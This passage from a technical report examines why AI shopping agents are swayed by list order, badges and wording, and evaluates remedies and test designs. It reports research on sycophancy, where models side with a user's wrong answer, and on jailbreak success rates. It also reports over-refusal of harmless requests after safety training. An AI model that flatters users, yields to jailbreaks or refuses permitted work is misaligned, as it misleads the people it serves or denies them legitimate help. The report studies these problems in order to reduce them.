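None of this evidence compares what agents bought for real customers with what the same customers would have chosen after seeing all the options. Complaints are unlikely to provide that comparison, because a typical loss may be too small to notice. If an agent overpays by 3% for a £60 pair of headphones, its user loses £1.80. A million such purchases would cost users £1.8 million, and only the shops and the companies that run the agents have the records to detect that loss.

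## Making a choice robust while the agent runs

A company that builds an agent on someone else's model usually cannot retrain that model, but it can change what the model reads, how many times it answers, and what ordinary software does with the answers. These remedies range from adding a one-sentence instruction to the prompt, which is the easiest but least reliable, to writing a few lines of code that make the final comparison instead of the model.

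### Telling the model to ignore position

Allouah and colleagues repeated their ACES shopping experiment after adding "Do not be influenced by the position of the product" to the prompt. The prompt also told the models to judge products only by title, price, ratings, reviews and "perhaps tags". Another version added that the user was price sensitive. The table shows the ratio of the odds of buying a product in the top row of the web page to the odds in the bottom row. A ratio of 1.0 would mean the row had no effect.

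| Model | Standard prompt | "Ignore position" | "Ignore position", price-sensitive user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.5 | 2.8 | 1.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.9 | 2.7 | 1.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9 | 1.5 | 0.8 |

Telling the models to ignore position left most of the effect in place. The researchers report no significant change for Claude or GPT-4.1, although the fall in Claude's top-row effect is about three times its standard error. When the models read a plain data list instead of a web page, Claude's preference for the first entry barely changed and GPT-4.1's fell by about a third.

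The remark about price had a much larger effect. Under the standard prompt, a 10% price cut raised a product's odds of being chosen by about 20%. With a price-sensitive user, the same cut raised them by 81% for Claude, 101% for Gemini and 165% for GPT-4.1. For Claude, moving up a row had offset a doubling of the price, but now it offset an increase of only about 11%. The "Overall Pick" badge no longer had a clear effect on Claude or GPT-4.1.

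This fits the pattern that position matters most when a model has little other basis for choosing. But the remark describes the user, so it is a remedy only if it is true. The weight on ratings fell by 45% in GPT-4.1, 58% in Claude and 75% in Gemini, so a user who cared about quality would have got a worse product. Some position bias also remained, and in Gemini it reversed to favour the bottom row.

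A prompt can also ask the model to reason step by step. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) found that this consistently reduces position bias, and that models which reason at length show almost none. The benefit is less certain for long lists. In *Overwhelmed by Choice*, Lin, Seth and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B up to 160 options, and step-by-step reasoning raised its accuracy but did little to reduce its preference for early options.

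### Voting and reordering

Another common remedy is to ask the same question several times and take the majority answer. This reduces random variation, but it can make a bias worse.

Suppose a model picks hotel A over hotel B 90% of the time when A is listed first and 40% of the time when A is listed second. The agent asks the model 11 times, always in the order the site uses, and takes the majority answer. If A is listed first, it wins the vote almost every time. If A is listed second, it wins only 25% of the time. Voting has increased the effect of list order from 50 percentage points to 75.

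A vote amplifies whatever the model tends to do. Voting assumes that correct reasoning converges on one answer more often than incorrect reasoning does, as *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) explains. This assumption can fail even when there is no list to reorder. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) found that majority voting hurt small models on most hard science problems.

The agent can instead ask equally often in each order. Hotel A's average share is then 65%, whichever order the site used, and being listed first no longer helps a seller. But 65% is not necessarily what the model would choose if position had no influence on it. The same two figures, 90% and 40%, fit at least two explanations:

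- Position adds a fixed bonus to a hotel's score, as in the ACES formula. Without the bonus, A would win 71% of the time.
- The model takes whatever is first half the time and compares the hotels properly the other half. When it does compare them, it picks A 80% of the time.

*A Cue's Hidden Price* warns against the same mistake. A model that always takes the first product scores exactly 50% in a test balanced for product order, which looks like indifference. With GPT-4o, the line "Only a few left in stock" offset a price premium of 6.1% when the product carrying it came first and 0.9% when it came second. Balancing the order gave 1.6%, which matches neither figure nor their midpoint.

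Under a stricter rule from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the agent compares each pair once in each order, accepts a verdict that stays the same and records anything else as a tie. In the example, A wins 36% of the time (0.9 × 0.4), B wins 6%, and the other 58% are ties, nearly all because the model picks the first hotel both times. The agent then needs a tie-breaker that doesn't depend on the list, such as the lower price.

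### What reordering buys and costs

Liu, Go and colleagues (2026) compared several of these methods on the same test in *Reducing Order Sensitivity in Decision Models*. Decision models assign a probability to each option instead of writing text, and companies use them for quick steps such as choosing an agent's next tool. The researchers trained a small one and tested it on exam questions, customer messages and web tasks. They measured its average accuracy over many orders of the options, then the share of items it got right in every order tested. The difference between the two is the accuracy that can be lost to an unlucky order.

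| Method | Average accuracy | Loss across orders, in points | Typical time with 151 options |
|---|---|---|---|
| One order | 67.9% | 10.4 | 0.04 s |
| Average of 2 random orders | 68.3% | 7.0 | 0.08 s |
| Average of 4 | 68.5% | 5.0 | 0.14 s |
| Average of 8 | 68.7% | 3.5 | 0.27 s |
| Shortlist, then every rotation | 68.5% | 0.0 | 2.8 s |

Using eight orders removed about two thirds of the loss but took eight times the computing. The method in the last row removed all of the loss. The model scores each option alone, keeps the best few, and then compares those several times, rotating their order so that each one appears in every position once. This used 14 to 32 times as many tokens (the units of text a model processes) as a single pass.

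Reordering protects less well when lists are longer. With eight random orders, the loss on one set of customer messages grew from 0.1 points with four options to 2.8 with 60. Part of this growth comes from the measure, because Liu and colleagues test as many orders as there are options, so an answer about 60 options has to hold up across 60 orders. Long tasks are harder too. On web tasks, the most robust of ten existing models kept 88.8% of its average success across orders at the first step but only 53.8% by the fifth. An agent that relies on reordering therefore has to repeat it at every step.

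Another method, which takes less compute, is to estimate how strongly a model favors each position and subtract that from its answers. This raised the loss from 10.4 points to 12.5. Liu and colleagues conclude that most of the order effect differed from question to question, so one correction for all questions could not remove it. Subtraction might work better on a consistent preference, such as GPT-4.1's for the left edge in ACES, but the preference would have to be estimated again after each model update.

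Splitting a long list into smaller comparisons helps. Lin and colleagues had the model choose within small groups and then among the winners. This raised accuracy by roughly 20 percentage points at 160 options, about as much as combining answers from shuffled lists did. They tested open models on reading questions and medical diagnosis, where one option is correct, so the gain for a shopper choosing between decent hotels is probably smaller. Bito, Ren and He (2025), in *Evaluating Position Bias in Large Language Model Recommendations*, got more stable recommendations by building a ranking through repeated selection instead of asking for it all at once. Developers can also save some computing by processing the shuffled lists as one batch, as *Quantifying and Mitigating Selection Bias in LLMs* (2025) does.

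Shuffling the options does not reduce the bias a badge causes, because the badge moves with the product. An agent also cannot shuffle offers that have not arrived yet. To avoid automatically choosing the first plumber who replies, the agent has to set a deadline, collect the quotes that arrive before it, and only then compare them.

### Putting the facts into one fixed form

Canonicalisation rewrites inputs into a standard form before the model evaluates them. It suits framing effects, which come from wording. Zhang and colleagues, who built the FrameBench-HPS test of gain and loss wording, replaced each statement of a probability with a sentence that gives both sides, such as "the probability of a positive outcome is 60%, and the probability of no positive outcome is 40%".

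They compared this with frame-robust prompting, an instruction to work out both probabilities and base the advice on them regardless of how the user phrased the outcome. They tested both methods on the 32 conversational scenarios described earlier.

| Method | Advice changed between gain and loss wording | Difference in risk rating (five-point scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Conversational wording, no remedy | 34.2% | 0.36 |
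| Frame-robust prompting | 22.8% | 0.15 |
| Canonicalisation | 6.7% | −0.01 |

Canonicalisation brought the changes down to the level of ordinary random variation (7.1%). This was close to guaranteed, because the software rewrites the gain version and the loss version into the same sentence, so the test compares a prompt with itself. The more informative result is that the instruction removed only a third of the effect, although it specified exactly what the model should do.

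Rewriting is the hard part in practice. Zhang and colleagues knew the probability in every scenario, so they could fill in a template. An airline may say only that its flights are "rarely late", which a template can't turn into a percentage. If another model does the rewriting, it may add or lose facts. Zhang and colleagues also point out that advice can be consistent and still bad, and they did not test whether the advice improved.

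A fixed form also introduces bias. For example, the standard sentence always puts the good outcome first. Having software sort every list by name protects the user from the site's ranking, but it always puts the same hotels at the top, so a random order is fairer to sellers.

Structured data can strengthen a different bias, the agent's response to badges and sales claims. In ACES, the "Overall Pick" badge would raise a product's share of Claude's purchases from 10% to 24.3% on the web page and to 58.4% in the plain data list. Similarly, in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, a best-seller claim citing 10,000 customers offset a price premium of 2.0% when the decision model Jev read the products as text and 10.8% when it read them as structured data. Converting a page to data is therefore not enough if these cues remain.

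### Answering the opposite question as well

Some framings have no standard form. One site calls a district lively and another calls it noisy, and neither gives a number. Lim, Kim and Whang (2026), in *DeFrame*, offer a procedure for such cases that uses four model calls:

1. The model answers the question, then rewrites it in the opposite framing.
2. It compares the two versions and writes a short guideline for answering both in the same way.
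3. It revises its original answer to follow the guideline.

In a hotel search, the model might first reject a district described as "noisy". It might then rewrite the question to call the district "lively", note that both words describe busy streets at night, and reconsider whether this traveller would mind.

Lim and colleagues tested fairness between groups of people, not anything like this. They used multiple-choice questions on stereotypes, prompts that invite harmful replies, and yes-or-no decisions about individuals. They ran eight models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

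On the stereotype questions, DeFrame cut the difference in bias between positive and negative wording by 92% on average. But the correct answer to all of those questions was "Unknown", so a model that just became more cautious would score well under both wordings. Always answering "Unknown" would make a shopping agent consistent too, but it would also stop the agent from buying anything.

The gain was smaller on the harmful prompts. For Llama 3.1 8B, the gap between the two wordings fell from 3.1 percentage points to 1.7. Asking the model to revise its answer, without using the opposite framing, produced almost half of that improvement. DeFrame is a reasonable idea for descriptions that have no numbers, but the case for using it in shopping is based on analogy.

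### Letting ordinary code do the ranking

The remedies described so far still have the model compare the options. An agent can instead split the task, so that the model reads the listings and fills in a table of facts, and ordinary code ranks the rows by a fixed formula. Given the same facts, the code picks the same hotel whatever order the rows are in.

Suppose a user wants a hotel near the station for no more than £150. Before the agent opens any listing, the user confirms two trade-offs: a minute's walk is worth £4, and one point of guest rating is worth £20. The code then calculates an adjusted cost for each hotel and books the lowest:

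adjusted cost = price + £4 × minutes' walk − £20 × (rating − 8)

| Hotel | Price | Walk | Rating | Text left out of the table | Adjusted cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arden | £140 | 4 min | 8.4 | "Overall Pick" | £148 |
| Bell | £105 | 9 min | 8.2 | "Only 2 rooms left" | £137 |
| Crown | £120 | 6 min | 8.8 | none | £128 |
| Duke | £165 | 2 min | 9.3 | "Best seller" | over the limit |

Crown wins by £9. The badges have no effect because the table has no column for them, and the popularity claims that misled models in Tang and colleagues' tests would be left out of the formula for the same reason. This is safer than asking a model to spot the cues and remove them. *SCI-Defense* (2026) takes the second approach, using a model to score how far a listing's text is meant to pressure the reader rather than inform. A plainly stated safety certificate should score low and a long list of endorsements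 high, but a model can get that distinction wrong. A fixed list of columns doesn't depend on that judgement, though it also discards informative cues.

In *LISTEN to Your Preferences*, Jovine, Ye and colleagues (2025) tested a similar method on flights, headphones and university exam timetables. The model reads what the user wants in plain language and proposes a weight for each attribute. Code scores every option and finds the winner. The model then reviews the winner's full details, criticises the choice and adjusts the weights, and the cycle repeats.

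For each task, an experienced person had ranked a sample of options by hand. The method did best when a simple weighted sum could reproduce that person's favourites. Otherwise, a knockout contest judged by the model was more reliable. For example, some people will not accept a 6 a.m. flight at any price, and capturing that takes a hard limit rather than a fixed price per hour.

Jovine and colleagues measured agreement with a person's ranking, not whether badges or list order swayed the choice. Their cycle also shows the model the winner's brand and description before it resets the weights, so sales wording can again influence the choice.

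### Where bias can return

The weights are the part most exposed to bias. If the model sets them after reading that Arden is "steps from the platform", it might decide that a minute's walk is worth £15. Arden's adjusted cost would then be £192 and Crown's £194, so the agent would choose Arden. In Sun and colleagues' example, a shopper's weights shift in a similar way when the shopper sees jam as a treat. Fixing the weights before the agent sees any listing prevents this shift. The user should also confirm them, because models give inconsistent answers about what the same flight or hotel is worth.

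Extraction can also go wrong. Suppose Bell's page says "moments from the station" and the model enters three minutes instead of nine. Bell's adjusted cost falls to £113, so Bell wins. The persuasive phrase has still influenced the booking, and the error looks like a fact in the table. Agents should take such figures from a map or a structured data feed where they can, and have the model quote the text behind each value it reads from a page.

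*Breaking the Autoregressive Chain* (2026), which deals with extracting product attributes, grades missing values separately from incorrect ones. The difference matters here because code can detect and act on a blank cell but not a plausible wrong number. However, filling the blank with an average can affect the choice. If Crown shows no rating and the code fills in the average of Arden's and Bell's, Crown's cost rises to £138 and Bell wins by £1. Filling in averages also rewards hotels that hide poor ratings. It is better for the agent to look for the rating elsewhere, or to check whether any realistic value would change the result.

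Even the way scores are calculated can bring back a bias. Jovine and colleagues put every attribute on a scale from 0 to 1 before applying the weights. If the code does this by giving the worst value on the list 0 and the best value 1, each hotel's score depends on the other hotels listed. With only price and rating, weighted equally, Crown scores 1.57 and Bell scores 1.00. If a hotel that costs £140 and has a rating of 4.0 is added, the range of ratings becomes so wide that Bell's 8.2 scores nearly as high as Crown's 8.8, and Bell wins by 1.88 to 1.57. The new hotel has acted as a decoy, even though nobody would book it. Weights in pounds per minute and pounds per rating point avoid this because they do not depend on which other hotels are listed.

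The formula also doesn't check whether its inputs are accurate, so an agent using it would buy the fake Christmas deals described earlier unless the code flagged prices far below the rest. It also leaves out any information that isn't in the table, such as a note about building work next door. One sensible compromise is to let the model check the winning option's page and reject that option if it finds a serious problem, but not re-rank the others.

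### Asking the user when the versions disagree

An agent that has several versions of an answer can also compare them to detect when its choice is unreliable. If reordering the hotels or removing a badge changes the choice, the agent can stop and ask the user.

Researchers have studied this signal mostly in small models that answer exam questions. *Second Guess* (2026) describes a system that gives a model the same question twice, adding "I don't know" as an option the second time. The system keeps the answer if the model repeats it and abstains if the model picks anything else. *One Model, Two Precisions* (2026) treats disagreement between answers to reordered versions of a question as a warning that an answer may be wrong. A system can use that warning to pass hard questions to a larger model.

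Ordinary code that compares the versions and triggers a question to the user is more dependable than letting the model decide when to ask. If "ask the user" is just another option on the list, whether the model chooses it can depend on its position. *Beyond the Evidence Boundary* (2026) tested MedGemma, a medical model, on a set of eye images. With the images blacked out, the model declined to answer 100% of the time when the option to decline was last on the list, and 0% of the time when it was first or in the middle. The models in the fake-deal test also rarely asked the shopper.

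Altered versions of a choice reveal a bias only if they differ in the feature that causes it. A model that always follows an expert endorsement will pick the same hotel however the list is ordered, so one version has to leave the endorsement out. Each extra version requires another model call and makes false alarms more likely. An agent might check its choice against three altered versions and interrupt the user if any of them gives a different result. If each version has an independent 10% chance of differing for no good reason, the agent will interrupt the user needlessly in about 27% of cases.

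In the earlier example, where hotel A won 90% of the time in one order and 40% in the other, a single check in both orders would lead to a question 58% of the time. Many such questions are not worth asking, because models disagree with themselves most when the options are nearly equal. A simple rule is to ask only when

chance of a wrong choice × loss from a wrong choice > cost of the interruption

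If the agent has a 30% chance of error and an interruption takes 50p worth of the user's time, it should ask about a mistake worth £3 (an expected loss of 90p) but not one worth £1 (30p). A non-refundable booking increases the loss from a mistake, which justifies more questions. These inputs are guesses. An agent that asks too often may also lead its user to approve everything without reading.

Some doubts call for more searching instead. In *Do not Abstain! Identify and Solve the Uncertainty* (2025), the model asks the user when the answer depends on a personal choice and otherwise looks for more documents. It asks only one question at a time. The agent can check Crown's website to see whether it allows free cancellation, but it should ask the traveller whether three minutes' less walking and a better rating are worth £15 more than Bell costs. The traveller's answer also gives the agent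 a better weight for the next trip.

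## Training and redesigning models to ignore irrelevant context

A company that trains its own model, or can change how the model computes its answers, can try to remove a bias from the model itself. A redesign can guarantee only that list order has no effect. Further training and edits to the model's internal state can also reduce the effect of badges and wording, but without any guarantee.

### How list order reaches the answer

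Most language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens and keeps a list of numbers, called a hidden state, for each token. It updates these hidden states layer by layer. In each layer, a step called attention mixes information from other tokens into each hidden state.

Two parts of attention depend on order. The causal mask lets each token draw only on itself and the tokens before it. If a page lists hotel A above hotel B, the model can use A's text when processing B's, but not the reverse. Position encoding adds information about each token's position, and the most common kind tends to weaken the influence of distant tokens.

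*Eliminating Position Bias of Language Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) shows from the transformer's equations that the order of the input can affect the output only through the attention mask and the position encoding. None of the other operations depends on position.

The causal mask favours the start of the text, and *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains why. In a three-token example, each token divides its attention equally between itself and any earlier tokens. After one layer, the last token gets 33% of its information from the first. This share rises to 61% after two layers, because the second and third tokens had already absorbed some of the first, and to 79% after three. Wu and colleagues prove that without position encoding the share approaches 100% as layers are added, regardless of the text's content. Position encoding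 favours recent text, so the two effects compete.

The proof covers a simplified network with only attention layers. The researchers also trained small networks on artificial data in which the right answer was equally likely to be in any position. These networks still favoured early items, and deeper ones did so more strongly. When the answer in the training data always matched the first or last item, networks with position encoding did worst on items in the middle. A model's design alone can therefore create position bias, and its training data can change the pattern.

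Interventions on larger models support parts of this account. Wang and colleagues blocked attention between 20 documents in Llama 3 8B, and the results suggested that the mask generally favoured distant text while the position encoding favoured nearby text. *Mitigate Position Bias in Large Language Models via Scaling a Single Dimension* (2024) reports that changing the mask in early layers shifted attention in later layers.

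None of this explains why GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured different slots on the same ACES page. Training probably accounts for some of the difference, though how it does so is conjecture. Web pages often list the best option first, so a model may learn to favour the first option. Preference training, in which a model learns from ratings of its answers, could add a bias if the raters favoured whichever answer they read first.

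Balanced training data does not eliminate position bias. Liu and colleagues trained their decision model on 891,107 examples, with the correct answer spread evenly over all positions. Its accuracy still fell by 10.4 points when an answer had to be right in every order tested.

### Penalising different answers

Consistency training uses pairs of inputs that differ only in irrelevant context. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, pair a clean prompt with a version that contains an added cue. The model answers the clean prompt, and the researchers then train it to give the same answer to the other version. If x is the clean prompt, x′ the version with the cue and y the model's answer to x, the loss is:

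loss = −ln P(y | x′)

Suppose a model picks the Crown hotel from a plain list. That choice becomes the training target, so nobody has to write a correct answer. When the list calls the Bell hotel a "best seller", the model gives Crown a probability of only 20%, so the loss is 1.61. Training adjusts the model to reduce the loss, which would be 0.11 if the probability rose to 90%. For a longer answer, the losses for each token are added together.

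A second method compares hidden states instead of answers:

loss = average of ‖h(x′) − h₀(x)‖²

Here h₀(x) is the original model's hidden state on the clean prompt, and h(x′) is the hidden state of the model being trained on the prompt with the cue added. The average covers all layers and the tokens that the two prompts share at the end.

Irpan and colleagues tested both methods on sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user. They trained the models on questions from three datasets, in which the user said they preferred a wrong answer, and then tested them on MMLU, a separate set of exam questions. The table shows how often each model avoided the user's wrong suggestion, with its accuracy on unmodified questions in brackets.

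| Model | Before | Trained on answers | Trained on hidden states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9% (61.0%) | 61.7% (61.6%) | 64.0% (58.6%) |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4% (76.9%) | 80.0% (78.7%) | 82.4% (77.7%) |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1% (65.9%) | 74.0% (66.0%) | 73.3% (66.5%) |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8% (81.4%) | 79.5% (82.3%) | 80.1% (83.3%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% (90.3%) | 89.2% (89.1%) | 86.7% (87.8%) |

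The Gemma models improved by about 10 to 15 points, mostly without losing accuracy. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the strongest model, improved by at most 3.2 points and became slightly less accurate. It ran with reasoning switched off, so the results provide little evidence about agents that reason at length.

The source of the target answers also affected accuracy. Training Gemini on answers from the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo lowered its accuracy from 90.3% to 66.4%.

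*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) adds two more versions of this training. One compares the internal states of the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately, and the other compares how the model distributes its attention. Both were competitive with the earlier methods on every type of attack tested, including prompts designed to frustrate the model over several turns.

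The method suits badges better than list order, because deleting a badge produces a clean prompt, but a list always has some order. For list order, a developer could train the model to match its average choice over many orders. The reordering would then happen in a single round of training rather than at every purchase.

Liu and colleagues tried the simpler method of repeating the training data with the options in a new order each time. After four passes, the loss across orders had fallen only from 10.4 points to 9.5. Four passes with the order unchanged raised it to 14.2, so the new orders helped, but repeating the data cancelled most of the benefit. This training rewards the correct answer in each order separately and never directly penalises the model for answering differently when the order changes.

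### Reading the options as a set

Redesigning a model can prevent the order of the options from affecting its answer at all. *Set-LLM* (Egressy and Stühmer, 2025) changes both parts of the model that carry information about order. Position numbers normally continue from one option to the next, but in Set-LLM every option starts from the same number. A new attention mask stops the tokens of one option from drawing on those of another. The model still reads the words within each option in order, and it can draw on all the options when it writes its answer.

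The new numbering and the mask are both necessary. With the numbering alone, the model could not distinguish "Paris is great, London is awful" from "Paris is awful, London is great", because the two adjectives would have the same position number. The mask ties each adjective to its own city.

Egressy and Stühmer prove that Set-LLM gives the same output for every order of the options. They fine-tuned five small models on four sets of multiple-choice questions. On one set of science questions, an ordinary Gemma 2B had an average accuracy of 56.3% across all orders, but it got only 26.9% of the questions right in every order. The Set-LLM version, with the same extra training, scored 65.0% on both measures.

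The guarantee holds only if the options are not numbered, because numbers would put the order back into the text. The researchers also had to run the model at higher numerical precision than usual, because rounding errors depend on the order of calculation and build up over the layers.

Tree attention, which Liu and colleagues tested in decision models, uses the same idea. It removed the 10.4-point loss and kept average accuracy at 67.9%. Each training step took about 1.2 times as long. A typical decision took 9% longer on short questions and 45% longer on long texts, far less extra time than asking in several orders. Adding tree attention to the finished model without retraining also removed the loss, but lowered average accuracy by 1.1 points.

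Accuracy depends on which connections a design removes. Liu and colleagues also tested a model that processes each option without seeing the question. The order of the options didn't affect this model's answers either, but average accuracy fell by 7.4 points. On questions containing a negation, such as "which is not", it scored 44.4%, compared with 68.0% for the ordinary model.

Wang and colleagues' method, PINE, needs no training. It lets the model relate each document to those before and after it, then assigns positions by relevance, with the most relevant document closest to the text being processed. The researchers prove that the documents' original order has no effect. When models judged pairs of reasoning answers, PINE raised accuracy by 8 to 10 percentage points, but it requires extra computation for every answer.

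*The Impossibility of Inverse Permutation Learning in Transformer Models* (2025) shows that the causal mask prevents a model from learning to put a shuffled list back into a standard order, because information cannot pass from later tokens to earlier ones. Ordinary software therefore has to sort the list before the model chooses from it.

Order-invariant designs don't reduce the effects of cues or framing. If Bell's description includes "best seller", the model responds to those words equally in every order. It also still responds to whether a site calls a district lively or noisy. A decoy can still sway the choice too, because the final comparison draws on every option.

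*RoToR* (2025) points out that practical tasks can mix inputs whose order is irrelevant with inputs whose order matters. If a user asks an agent to "book the second one", the agent needs to know which hotel came second. The software therefore has to mark which parts of a page are interchangeable, which is easy in a data feed but harder in a screenshot.

### Editing hidden states to reduce framing effects

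Framing changes the text itself, so a remedy inside the model has to change how the model responds to that text. Hwang and colleagues, who built the FRAGILE benchmark, propose a method called VALIGN that leaves the model's weights alone and has three steps:

1. A system prompt tells the model to step back from urgency, vividness and emotional pull, and to let its core values guide its judgement.
2. The software adds a "value direction" to the hidden state of the last token, about two thirds of the way through the layers.
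3. It removes the parts of that hidden state that change most with framing.

To find the value direction, the researchers ask the model which values it bases its decisions on and record the resulting hidden state. To find the framing directions, they subtract the hidden states for plain scenarios from those for reworded ones and keep the four main directions of change. The two edits are:

h* = h + αw

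h′ = h* − Σᵢ (h* · vᵢ)vᵢ

Here w is the value direction, α sets its strength, and the vᵢ are the framing directions. Suppose a hidden state has only two numbers, and framing affects only the second. A plain description gives (3, 2) and an urgent one gives (3, 5). Adding a value direction of (1, 0) gives (4, 2) and (4, 5). Removing the framing direction turns both into (4, 0), so the model makes the same decision for both descriptions.

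Real hidden states have thousands of numbers, and framing does not separate so neatly. The table shows how often decisions changed on FRAGILE.

| Model | No remedy | Told to judge objectively | VALIGN's system prompt alone | Full VALIGN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 28.6% | 50.7% | 20.8% | 13.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 21.9% | 52.3% | 21.0% | 18.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 32.3% | 53.1% | 22.0% | 21.1% |

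Hwang and colleagues conclude that simpler remedies make framing effects worse. Asking for step-by-step reasoning and using an existing method for steering hidden states also raised the rate at which answers differed between framings. But two unrelated answers to a two-option question would differ about half the time, which is close to the rates in the third column. The instruction may have disrupted the models' choices in general, without making them more sensitive to framing. The researchers note that such prompts often changed the models' answers to the original scenarios.

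Their own system prompt is also an exception to that conclusion. Alone, it produced nearly all of the improvement in Qwen, but only part of it in Llama and little in Mistral. In the gain and loss tests by Zhang and colleagues, one instruction removed a third of the effect, so instructions do not always backfire.

VALIGN requires access to a model's hidden states, which companies that sell closed models do not normally provide. Most developers of shopping agents can use only the system prompt.

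### Ignoring context that matters

A hotel-booking agent that learns to ignore "best seller" might also ignore "non-refundable", another short phrase in the same part of the listing. The best evidence on this risk comes from research on jailbreaks, which are prompts that disguise a harmful request, for example as role play. Irpan and colleagues trained models to refuse a disguised request whenever they had refused the same request stated plainly.

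Training on answers cut the success rate of jailbreaks against Gemini 2.5 Flash from 67.8% to 2.9% on one test. But the model also answered fewer harmless requests that merely look harmful, down from 98.1% to 73.1% on one set and from 89.5% to 77.9% on another. With training on hidden states, it answered 95.2% and 81.4% of these requests, but 52.2% of the jailbreaks still worked.

These were small sets of deliberately difficult prompts, so the loss in ordinary use would be smaller. Irpan and colleagues expect that adding harmless requests to the training data would help, but they did not test this. They also warn that their models may have learned to ignore too much. The steady exam scores do little to rule this out, because an unmodified exam question contains no extra context for the model to ignore by mistake.

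VALIGN had mixed effects on accuracy, so a model can become more consistent while making worse decisions. In conflicts between social roles, accuracy with VALIGN was lower than on the reworded scenarios by 18.8 points for Mistral under one type of framing and by 14.3 for Llama under another, but 16.5 points higher for Qwen. In medical triage, accuracy rose for all three models, but only to 46–54% on two-option questions, about the same as guessing.

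As a sensible precaution, developers could train a shopping agent on pairs of examples that differ only in a badge, where its choice should stay the same, and on pairs that differ in whether the user might need to cancel, where its choice should change. They would still have to decide which cues are irrelevant, and a model that learns to ignore every badge will also ignore the reliable ones.

Consistency training also preserves any fault in the model's answer to the clean prompt. In the jailbreak tests, Irpan and colleagues dealt with this by keeping only requests that the model had refused when asked plainly. A developer cannot filter as easily when two hotels are about equally good, because there is no right answer to check against.

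### Narrow learning

Training may also remove only the bias it targets. The sycophancy test used new questions but the same kind of cue, a user who suggests a wrong answer, so it cannot show whether the training would help against an expert endorsement or a sales badge. The jailbreak tests included some disguises that were not in the training data, but the results combine them with ones that were. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) used 100 harmful requests for training and 100 different ones for testing, all in the same format.

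The experiment with shuffled options allows a more direct comparison. On the four datasets from the same domains as the training data, four passes cut the average loss across orders from 9.0 points to 7.6. On the three datasets from other domains, the average loss fell only from 12.4 to 12.0. On one of those three, which contains virtual assistant requests with 60 options, the loss rose from 11.0 to 15.1.

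VALIGN, by Hwang and colleagues, has a similar limit. Its step for removing framing directions helped Llama only with the kinds of rewrite used to build those directions, which changed the time horizon or the vividness of a description. Without this step, Llama changed its decision in 45.6% of cases under time framing instead of 13.3%, and in 32.5% under vivid wording instead of 13.4%. For rewrites that stressed a value, which were not used to build the directions, leaving the step out made almost no difference (11.9% compared with 12.8%).

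## Testing agents and limiting what they may do

Training a model to resist one kind of cue may leave its response to other cues unchanged, so a company that sells a hotel-booking agent has to test the finished product. It should also assume that its tests will miss something, and limit the damage that a bad booking can do.

### Changes that should and should not affect a booking

The company can start with saved search pages, each paired with a user's request. It can then make copies that each differ from the original in one respect and compare the agent's bookings across the versions.

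| Change | Should the booking change? |
|---|---|
| The hotels appear in reverse order | No |
| "9 in 10 guests would return" becomes "1 in 10 guests would not return" | No |
| The tester gives a badge to a hotel chosen at random | No |
| The page gains a hotel that is dearer and worse rated than another | No |
| The inbox shows that the user is rich, and the request is for the cheapest room | No |
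| The user may have to cancel | Yes, towards refundable rates |
| The user has a bad knee | Yes, towards a shorter walk |
| The usual winner's price rises by 40% | Yes, away from that hotel |
| The usual winner has no rooms left | Yes, to another hotel |

Without the last four rows, an agent that ignored everything would pass. The direction of the change also matters. Cherep and colleagues wrote user profiles in opposite pairs, such as a user who values expert recommendations and one who distrusts them. An agent that follows an expert's endorsement for both is ignoring the user's preferences.

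Testers also need to clean the original pages, because a sales phrase already in a listing would make it harder to measure the effect of one they add. Cherep and colleagues used a small language model to remove products with phrases such as "top-rated" in their titles.

Some test pages should have exactly one right answer, because an agent can choose consistently and still be wrong. A tester can write a request with four requirements and list only one hotel that meets them all. *CAVEAT* (2026), a shopping benchmark, adds commercial pressure to such tasks. Each task has a best product for the user, and the simulated platform promotes a random set of other products using only true information. Because the set is random, a drop in performance can't be explained by the promoted products being nearly as good as the best one.

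However, the promoted set never includes the best product, so an agent that avoided everything promoted would do well. A hotel test should sometimes put the badge on the correct hotel. It should also include pages with no suitable hotel, where the agent should book nothing and tell the user. Models may do poorly on these pages. In *LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI* (2025), simulated shoppers that were free to leave without buying still put a product in the cart in 76 of 80 sessions.

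### Comparing flips with ordinary variation

To find out how often bookings change by chance, the company has to run the unchanged page more than once. Suppose the page has two hotels, and the agent books hotel A with probability p₁ from the original page and p₂ from the altered one. Two runs will then disagree this often:

one run on each page: p₁(1 − p₂) + p₂(1 − p₁)

two runs on the same page, averaged over both pages: p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)

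Subtracting the second line from the first leaves (p₁ − p₂)². If the change cuts hotel A's share from 60% to 50%, runs on different pages disagree 50% of the time and runs on the same page disagree 49%. Hotel A loses a sixth of its bookings, but the flip rate rises by only one percentage point. A small bias is therefore much easier to detect from choice shares than from the flip rate.

Flip rates are still worth reporting because opposite shifts can cancel out in an average share. If a badge adds 30 points to one hotel's share and takes 30 from another's, the average change is zero, but each hotel's flip rate rises by nine points.

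Repeating a test reduces only random error. If an agent prefers one option when it values the options separately and another when it compares them directly, as models sometimes did in Ford and colleagues' tests, repeating each question will confirm both preferences. Tests therefore have to vary the question as well as repeat it.

### How many trials, and on how many hotels

The simplest test of position bias shows the agent two identical hotels. An unbiased agent would book the first one half the time. The company wants to know how many trials it needs to detect a first-place share of 60%. By convention, it accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm and asks for 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting the bias if it exists:

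n = [(1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.6 × 0.4)) / (0.6 − 0.5)]² ≈ 194

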